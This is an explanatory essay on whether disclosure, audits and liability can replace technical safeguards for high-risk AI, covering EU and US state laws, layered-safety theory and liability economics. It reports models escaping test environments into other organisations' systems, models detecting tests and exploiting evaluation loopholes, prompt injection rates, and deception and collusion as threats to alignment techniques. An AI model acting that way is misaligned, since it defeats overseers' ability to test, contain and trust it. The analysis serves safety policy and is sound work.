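# Can transparency and accountability substitute for technical mitigations in high-risk AI deployment?

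## What counts as a technical mitigation, as transparency and as accountability

Public bodies, employers, hospitals and carmakers now give AI systems work in which a mistake can deprive someone of an income or a job, or kill them. Engineers can make these systems safer, but no method works every time. Lawmakers have responded largely with measures that act on the organisation rather than the software: duties to disclose, outside audits, human checks on the system's output, and liability for harm. Supporters argue that these measures can make up for some of what engineering cannot yet deliver. Critics answer that the burden of such rules outweighs their benefits. "Safeguard" can mean either a piece of code or a filing with a regulator, so the terms need defining first.

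In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a welfare office pays housing benefit to 50,000 households and has the staff to investigate 2,000 of them a year. It buys software that scores each claim for the likelihood of fraud, and investigators start with the highest scores. The software may give honest people high scores because their records resemble those of people whom earlier investigators caught. For a family living on the benefit, a wrong flag can lead to a suspended payment and then unpaid rent.

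Some of the protections in this case are built into the software. The vendor removes nationality and postcode before training, makes the program return no score when a record is incomplete, and prevents it from suspending a payment by itself. The other protections are oversight. They depend on people, and the code could be identical without them. A caseworker must read the file before stopping any money. The office publishes a description of the system with its yearly error rate. A national authority can inspect the system and order the office to switch it off, and a claimant whom the system flagged wrongly can appeal and recover the lost payments.

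### The basic terms

A technical mitigation is a measure built into an AI system or its computing environment that makes a harmful act less likely or less damaging. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, the usual examples are safety training (adjusting the model so that it declines dangerous requests), filters (separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs) and isolation (running the model where it cannot reach the internet or other people's machines). Testing is a borderline case, because it lowers risk only when the result leads someone to change the system or decide against using it. Residual risk is the risk left after all the mitigations are in place.

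Transparency means giving people outside the developer information about a system, its risks or its failures. Accountability means that an organisation must answer for its conduct to someone who can impose consequences, such as a fine, damages or an order to withdraw the product.

People often confuse transparency with accountability, and the welfare office shows how they differ. Suppose it publishes the fact that seven in ten of the households it investigated had done nothing wrong, and a newspaper prints the figure. If no court, regulator or elected council can make the office change anything, it may carry on as before while remaining fully transparent. Publication can still do some good, since embarrassment is a consequence of a kind and voters sometimes act on what they read. But then the accountability comes from the voters, and it is only as strong as their interest in the matter. Accountability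 also depends on transparency, because a regulator that can fine the office can do little with that power if it never learns the error rate.

The value of transparency also depends on who receives the information. Public disclosure reaches researchers, journalists, customers and competitors, any of whom may notice something an official would miss. It also reaches attackers, and companies leave trade secrets out of it. Confidential disclosure to a regulator can include sensitive details, but its value depends on a single agency having the expertise to understand the material and the will to act on it. Most of the laws described below use both kinds of disclosure, and they tend to keep the most revealing documents confidential.

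Having a caseworker read each file does not fit neatly into any of these definitions. It belongs with the oversight measures because it relies on a person's judgement, although the screen that shows the caseworker why the system flagged a claim is a technical feature. It is not transparency, because it happens inside the organisation, or accountability, because a caseworker cannot fine their employer. Audits are also a mixed case. They give outsiders information they have more reason to trust than the company's own account, but whether a bad audit has consequences depends on who reads it and what they can do.

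High-risk deployment means any use of AI where failure can seriously harm safety, health or rights. This includes systems for hiring, benefits, medicine or driving, and the most capable general-purpose models, which European law treats as a separate category.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

Whether oversight can substitute for engineering depends heavily on what "substitute" means. Suppose, for illustration, that the welfare office's system as delivered sends investigators to 1,000 honest households a year, and that a better-built version would send them to 200.

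A full substitute is a measure that, used alone, reduces risk as much as the technical mitigation it replaces. Caseworker review would be a full substitute if it brought the number down to 200 while the office kept the cruder system. A partial substitute removes some of the risk left by a weak or missing technical mitigation. Caseworker review would be a partial substitute if it brought the number down to 700, and the office would have a reason to use it while waiting for better software.

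A complement is a measure that works better when technical mitigations are present, or that causes them to be built. Caseworkers with 1,000 bad flags to get through may approve most of them unread. If better software cut that number to 200, they might have time to check them properly, and the review would add more. Publishing the error rate could be a complement in the second sense if it led the council to make the vendor fix the product, but this works only if someone knows how to build the fix. An authority can also order the office to switch the system off, which removes the risk but ends the deployment, so it is not substitution in any of these senses.

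A measure can be both a partial substitute and a complement, and a claim that is true for one meaning may be false for another. For example, evidence that audits led companies to improve their products would support calling audits a complement, but it would not show that an audited company can do without the improvements.

Those who favour adding oversight usually have defence in depth in mind, which means using several protective layers so that if one fails, another catches the failure. This arrangement is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one fault or circumstance defeats several layers at once. For example, if the office's income records are wrong, the software will flag an honest claim, and the caseworker will confirm the flag after checking it against the same records.

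### How reliable technical mitigations are now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent assessment of general-purpose models and covers evidence published before December 2025. They found that safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. Attacks meant to draw harmful output from a model had become harder, but users could still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Techniques for reducing errors such as fabricated facts or faulty code did not lower failure rates enough for many high-stakes settings. If a developer releases a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), others can remove the model's safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall the model.

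Isolation has since failed in practice as well. Mascellino (2026), in the September news report *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents of models reaching beyond their test environments. A failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many tests were run, but the incidents show that containment at three leading developers was not dependable.

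Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Developers rely partly on such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and they summarise the tests in the reports they publish and send to regulators. A misleading test can therefore weaken both the safeguards and the disclosure, which is the kind of common-cause failure that layering is supposed to prevent.

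### What the European rules require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties of all three kinds for high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so it very probably covers the welfare office's software. The provider must manage risk throughout the system's life, putting design changes ahead of warnings, and must control the quality of training data. It must also keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, tell the deployer about known limits, design the system so that people can oversee it, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must report serious incidents to a national authority, ordinarily within 15 days. Before using such a system, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register the use. The EU has delayed the start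 of these duties. Fines for breaking them go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so the vendor in the example may face a fine that the welfare office does not.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Signatories set out in advance what level of risk they will accept, assess the model against it, apply safety and security mitigations, and do not go ahead if the remaining risk is too high. They send a report on each model to the AI Office, the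 Commission's regulator for such models, and with some exceptions they bring in independent evaluators. They must also report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The public gets summaries at most, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk.

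Both European instruments therefore require disclosure in addition to measures that make the system itself safer, but the American state laws are structured differently.

### What the American state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to developers of models trained using more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in revenue the year before. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime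 without supervision, or evading control.

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it will test for and manage severe risks from its models. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far third parties were involved. The developer sends summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default, and these stay confidential.

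Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it subverts the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises catastrophic risk. Mascellino described escapes from test environments but did not mention any injuries, so those escapes would seem to fall outside the definition unless they met the deception clause.

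The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a reasonable concern over catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. The rules do not list the press among these recipients. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

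Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% under the EU rules. I think what triggers the penalty matters more than its size in any such law.

 

A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. The Act sets no minimum standard for what the framework must promise, so a developer that promises little mitigation can comply by doing little. This allows symbolic compliance, in which a developer meets the form of a rule without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change.

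Earlier drafts of SB 53 went further. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made disclosure of the internal-use assessments confidential instead of public. One version would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

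New York and Illinois have since passed laws very similar to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53 nearly word for word, but it requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, and bars them from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file there. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists whistleblower protections only in the California law and a registration scheme only in New York's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size before the law took effect.

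Illinois added the audit requirement that California had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party for annual compliance audits. The incident deadlines in the table come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the New York dates from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

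| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
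| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Distinctive feature | Whistleblower protection | Dedicated office and registration | Annual independent audit |

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its framework promised, so it can be no more demanding than the framework. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, the think tank CSIS found that the more demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The statutes mainly add the risk of a penalty if a company stops publishing its framework or ignores what it has published.

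### The White House accord

The main federal instrument is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mascellino describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that those controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess them again, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

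The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

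The accord goes further than SB 53 by calling for outside audits and for controls on the models themselves. But it creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding while saying AI firms should police themselves. A company that missed the December deadline would have to explain itself to its own board and perhaps to the press, but no regulator could fine it under the accord.

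## The theory of layered safety

The successive checks in the White House accord are a form of defence in depth, an old idea in safety engineering. Engineers often draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, because a hazard gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) found that AI developers were adopting layered safety, with layers ranging from training, through filters and monitoring, to society's capacity to recover from harm. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommends that companies apply this approach to the models they use internally. It proposes combining technical checks for models that covertly pursue their own goals with oversight bodies, disclosure to selected government agencies and joint emergency plans.

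As an argument for adding oversight to AI systems with weak safeguards, the idea has four premises:

1. No technical mitigation is reliable enough alone.
2. Oversight catches some of the failures that get past the technical mitigation.
3. Oversight fails for different reasons than the technical mitigation does.
4. Oversight acts in time to prevent the harm.

If all four are true, adding oversight lowers the risk, but it does not follow that a developer could leave out the technical layer.

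### How unreliable a single safeguard is

For general-purpose models, the evidence for the first premise is strong. Bengio and colleagues looked at prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. In developers' own figures, the success rate fell slightly over time, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The safeguards may perform much better against a single try. If the tries were independent, a safeguard that stopped 93% of them would still fail at least once in ten tries about half the time.

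How reliable a system needs to be depends on what a failure would do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that engineers of critical computer systems typically aim for less than one failure in every billion occasions on which the system has to work. Nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate such a rate, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, and they call proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI speculative. However, testing can be enough for everyday risks, such as a program booking the wrong meeting room, which do not call for an outside auditor.

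The premise supports adding a second layer of safety, but that layer could also be technical. Nuclear power stations, which Bloomfield and Rushby use as a model, have three technical systems: a control system for normal running, a limitation system that steps in when the plant drifts towards danger, and a shutdown system built to a much higher standard than the other two. The case for human or legal oversight therefore depends on it adding something that more software would not. The main candidate is that oversight fails for different reasons than software does.

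### What a second layer is worth

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". For two layers the calculation is short:

chance that harm gets through = chance that the first layer misses × chance that the second layer misses, given that the first one did

People often estimate the chance that two safety layers will both fail by multiplying their individual failure rates, which is correct only if the layers fail independently.

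Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 hazardous events a year and its technical layer misses 100 of them. Overseers who catch 70% of those 100 leave 30 harms. But if the overseers work from the same logs as the technical layer, neither can detect an event missing from the logs. The overseers might then catch only 10% of the 100, which leaves 90 harms.

| Arrangement | Events that reach the overseers | Share they catch | Harms |
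|---|---|---|---|
| Technical layer only | None | None | 100 |
| Technical layer and separate oversight | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Technical layer and oversight using the same logs | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| Oversight only, equally skilled | 1,000 | 70% | 300 |
| Oversight only, matching the best pair | 1,000 | 97% | 30 |

In this example, separate oversight is a valuable partial substitute, since it removes 70 of the 100 harms that weak engineering lets through. To substitute fully for the technical layer, overseers would have to handle all 1,000 events, ten times as many. They would need to catch 90% of them to do as well as the technical layer did alone, and 97% to reduce harms to 30.

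The example also shows how a test of oversight can mislead. Suppose the overseers can catch 690 of the 900 events that the technical layer already stops, but only 10 of the 100 that it misses. A trial on all 1,000 events would give them a success rate of 70%, even though they would catch only 10% of the events that get past the technical layer. To find out what a second layer adds, someone has to test it on the first layer's misses, which are hard to collect because nobody noticed them at the time.

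For oversight to prevent harm, an overseer has to receive the information, recognise the danger and have the power to stop it. If each of these steps succeeds nine times in ten, the overseer catches about 73% of the events. When no regulator can act on a published report, the first two steps may succeed but the third fails. Experiments are needed to measure how often human reviewers recognise a bad output, because the formula only combines success rates that are already known or assumed.

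### Layers that fail together

Aerospace has several examples of common-cause failure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean in 1982 and lost all four engines, which restarted once the plane had dropped below the ash. The aircraft could fly on one engine, and the industry thought losing all four was so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The paper also describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which the same maintenance staff had left the same seals out of all three engines. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance computers, one as a backup. A number too large for the software shut down one computer, and the other shut down milliseconds later for the same reason.

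A safety layer can fail together with the AI system it checks if both rely on the same information. Bloomfield and Rushby describe self-driving cars in which one program plans the route and a second checks the plan for safety, using the same computer model of the surroundings. If the car's perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, that person is missing from the model, and the second program cannot protect them.

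Engineers try to avoid this through diversity. They may have separate teams build the layers, or give each layer a different source of information, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by both air pressure and radar. Downer reports that in experiments, diverse designs were safer than identical ones but less safe than they would be if fully independent. Bloomfield and Rushby add that no feasible test can establish independence well enough to justify multiplying the layers' failure rates. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would together fail once in 100 million if they were independent, but an engineer has no strong reason to believe they are, because some situations are hard enough that every layer may fail.

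Oversight should therefore draw on different information as well as different people. In the welfare office, a caseworker who phones the employer or asks the family for payslips might find an error in the income records that misled the software.

Using a second AI model as the overseer adds less diversity than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues compared programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. A majority vote among five of them produced less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. Partly for such reasons, *Law at the Speed of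 AI* (2026), which is about keeping AI agents within the law, proposes spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

### Shared weaknesses among AI safety techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far this problem affects methods for making models safe. They begin by comparing one technique that has a 1% chance of failure with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance, in two extreme cases. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than relying on the single technique.

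They then compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Safety costs so much that developers will not pay for it.
- Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims (deception).
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment).
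- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model carries the lessons of safety training into new situations in a dangerous way (bad generalisation).

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it, according to Dung and Mai |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours what they prefer | Capability jumps, deception, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation |
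| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | The same five and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | The same five and collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, bad generalisation |
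| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker systems, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, bad generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five weaknesses, so a developer who combines all three may gain much less safety than three independent layers would provide. Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair because bad generalisation is the only weakness they share, although it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

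These are the two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and some are shaky. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. When techniques share a weakness, each has some chance of failing under the same condition, but they won't necessarily fail together, and the paper does not estimate how often they would.

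Dung and Mai left monitoring and governance out of the comparison, but they suggest that both are promising extra layers because they differ so much from the training methods. This is the third premise of the argument for oversight, and it seems to hold for some of the seven conditions but not others. Emergent misalignment in a model does not stop a court from hearing a claim. But a model that behaves well only in tests can mislead an auditor who relies on those tests. If judging an answer is as hard as producing it, a regulator's staff will struggle to judge it, just as the people who rate outputs do. And a company that refuses to pay for a safer training method may not want to pay for a thorough audit either.

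### Layers that act after the harm

A caseworker who reads a file before stopping a payment can prevent harm, and so can an auditor who examines a model before its release. Incident reports, investigations and damages come after the harm, so they can only prevent it from happening again.

Suppose a fault in the welfare office's software wrongly suspends payments to two families a day. If the office discovers the fault immediately but takes the full 15 days that EU law normally allows for reporting a serious incident, 30 families will have lost payments before the authority learns of it. An order to switch off the software would then protect the families who would have been affected next. The 30 can recover their money, but any who were evicted in the meantime may not get their homes back.

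The value of such a layer depends on how often the harm would recur. A perfect response to the first of 20 similar accidents caused by the same fault would prevent the other 19, but it would prevent nothing if the fault caused a single disaster of the kind SB 53 covers, with more than 50 deaths. In the formula, the second layer's chance of missing the first event is 100%, however competent the investigators are.

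Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion from general engineering practice. They distinguish between avoiding faults, containing faults before they do damage, and recovering after a failure. Recovery suits new technologies when society can accept some failures and learn from them, but it does not directly apply when the harm would be irreversible or existential. They still see recovery methods as useful for detecting near misses, so that someone can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage.

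That works only if the authorities learn of near misses, and SB 53's narrow definition of an incident can exclude an escape that hurts nobody. Liability can also have an effect before harm occurs by giving a company a reason to be careful, but that incentive doesn't itself catch failures.

### The order of controls

Safety engineers rank the layers. They generally prefer to remove a hazard through design, then to add protection against whatever remains, and only then to rely on information. A machine with no exposed blade is safe even if nobody reads the manual. A guard over the blade works as long as it stays in place. A warning label works only if people read it, understand it and act on it every time.

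The EU AI Act applies this order to high-risk systems. Under Article 9(5), as consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Where appropriate, it must then add mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information the Act requires and, where appropriate, training. Article 9 does not assign human review a place in this order, but review by a caseworker who can block a decision looks most like a control measure.

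The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify a threshold or who makes that judgment. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, takes this requirement to mean that a provider should not deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures leave the risk too high. He also notes that the Act has no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. On his reading, disclosure cannot justify deploying a system whose risk remains unacceptable, but much depends on who decides what is acceptable.

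ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, has set a similar order for longer. The European edition, published in BSI's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012), required manufacturers to consider inherently safe design first, protective measures second and "information for safety" third. Its annexes, which the standards bodies had revised after the European Commission objected, explained where the standard fell short of EU law. According to one annex, a manufacturer still had to apply the other types of control after the first or second had made the risk acceptable, unless they would not improve safety.

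The same annex did not allow manufacturers to claim any additional risk reduction for information given to users. EU law required manufacturers to tell users about residual risks. These are by definition the risks that remain after the controls, so telling users about them could not reduce them further.

The organisations that certify medical devices for the European market thought this went too far. In the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), they and several industry associations said that an instruction telling the user how to avoid a danger, such as "check the tube for air before starting the pump", could count as a control, but a statement of the danger that remains, such as "one pump in 10,000 delivers the wrong dose", could not. The Commission had not accepted the paper, and CEN-CENELEC, the European standards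 bodies, have since replaced the 2012 edition. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* still puts safe design first and protective measures second.

Both sides agreed that disclosing a residual risk does not make the harm less likely, although they disagreed about instructions. Publishing the welfare office's error rate does not seem to reduce wrong flags either. Telling caseworkers to ignore the score when a claimant has just changed jobs, however, might protect some families from being wrongly flagged. The medical-device rule concerns information for users, who usually cannot change the product. A regulator who receives the same error rate can order a repair, so the rule does not show how useful confidential reports to an authority are.

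Research on AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, supports using the layers together. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the technical safeguards it covers as complementary layers that designers should not substitute for one another. For instance, blocking an agent's bad actions at the last moment cannot fully undo the effect of poisoned data it has already taken in. If technical layers cannot fully replace each other, there is little reason to expect a published report to replace one of them.

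### Whether extra layers breed neglect

The argument so far has assumed that adding a layer does not weaken the others. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) challenges that assumption. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that more guards could reduce security for three reasons. Each new guard might be a traitor who could defeat the whole force. Guards might make less effort because they expected colleagues to act, which he called social shirking. And managers who felt better protected might take more risks.

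The concern about traitors is an example of a layer that adds its own way of failing. Downer's engineering example is an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. Extra engines make it less likely that all of them will fail, but more likely that one will explode. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. An outside auditor with a copy of a model's weights could pose a similar problem, because the weights could then be stolen from one more place.

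Social shirking seems to be the more general threat to AI oversight. A developer's safety team may test less carefully if it knows that an auditor will follow. The auditor may trust the team's results, and the board committee may trust the auditor. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a mathematical paper, shows that because of this kind of free-riding, adding redundancy can make a system less reliable.

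Whether this happens depends on how strongly people react to having company. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed this by changing one assumption in Sagan's illustration. Sagan had started with a guard who is 75% effective and taken 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, each time. Working these rules through gives the following chances that at least one guard succeeds:

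| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, a third guard already does slight harm and a sixth makes the force useless. Under the mildest rule, nearly every added guard helps, though by less each time. Bunn found the multiplying rules more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not believe that effort falls to zero after a handful of guards. But neither he nor Sagan had public data on the real figure. The second guard is worth having under all three rules, so even Sagan's numbers are a reason to avoid a fifth or sixth layer, but not to avoid adding a first layer of oversight to a technical one.

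Bunn also argued that having more guards can improve performance. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, while a larger force may stand its ground. With enough people, a facility can require two to be present for any critical task, which makes a single traitor less dangerous.

Other replies were mixed. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. In the simulation, infiltration by traitors made security fall as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Greater risk-taking did not by itself make the policy backfire, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. The simulation shows what would follow if Sagan's mechanisms operated as he described,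 but not how strong they are at a real facility.

Bunn proposed that independent teams use mock attacks to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance. American nuclear plants already held such exercises, with guards and attackers using equipment similar to laser tag. He recognised that the exercises had a weakness, because guards who know they are in a test are less likely to shirk.

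AI oversight could avoid that weakness more easily. An authority could plant known errors in reviewers' files without telling them which files or when. It could then compare how many errors they catch when they believe they are the last check with how many they catch when they believe someone else will look afterwards. If the technical layer had already let the planted errors through, the test would also measure how much the reviewers add to that layer.

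## The theory of incentives

Oversight can also reduce risk without catching any failures. A company that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to build better safeguards, or to delay the product's release until it has them. Economists have modelled this effect in accident law for half a century and have worked out fairly precisely when the threat of payment reduces risk.

### Liability compared with regulation

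*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, is the standard comparison of liability, where victims sue after the harm, with regulation, where an authority sets safety requirements beforehand. Shavell identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it could escape a lawsuit, and how much the system costs to run.

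Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company understands the risk better than regulators do. AI developers usually do, because they hold the test results and employ the people who built the system. But misleading tests can fool developers too, so their advantage is smaller than it looks. A regulator may even know more than developers about some risks. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell allowed for a danger that all companies share but only the regulator can measure. A regulator that receives incident reports from every developer might notice a shared fault before any developer does.

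Liability deters a company less once the harm it could cause exceeds what it owns. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a judgment of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines which AI developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money. These assessments are based on finances from mid-2025 and are probably out of date for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were growing fast. But no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people.

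A company can escape a lawsuit when victims do not know what harmed them or cannot prove it. Shavell's examples were health and environmental risks, whose source is often hard to trace. AI harms vary widely in how easily they can be traced. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car knows whom to sue. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored the application, and the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to show that the attacker used a particular model. Even when the cause is clear, the developer, the deployer and the user can each blame the others.

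Lawsuits are also expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Liability costs little until somebody gets hurt, whereas regulation usually costs money every year, so liability can be cheaper for rare accidents. But few people will sue over a loss smaller than the legal bill. A family that loses one housing payment because software wrongly flagged it for fraud will rarely hire a lawyer, so the vendor could pay nothing for thousands of such errors.

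On these criteria, liability suits self-driving cars fairly well. It is a poor fit for benefits software, where losses are small and hard to trace, and for the most capable general models, whose worst accidents would be too large for anyone to pay for.

### What a firm gains from a mitigation

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million in harm. A mitigation that costs $5 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $10 million a year to $2.5 million, a saving of $7.5 million, so the mitigation is worth building.

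Whether the firm builds it depends on the firm's own bill. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about average costs tries to minimise this sum:

cost of precautions + chance of an accident × chance of having to pay × the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller

The table applies the formula to firms in different positions. It assumes that a firm's liability does not depend on how careful it was.

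| The firm's position | What the mitigation saves the firm each year | Does it pay $5 million for the mitigation? |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | $7.5 million | Yes |
| Pays in full 70% of the time | $5.25 million | Yes |
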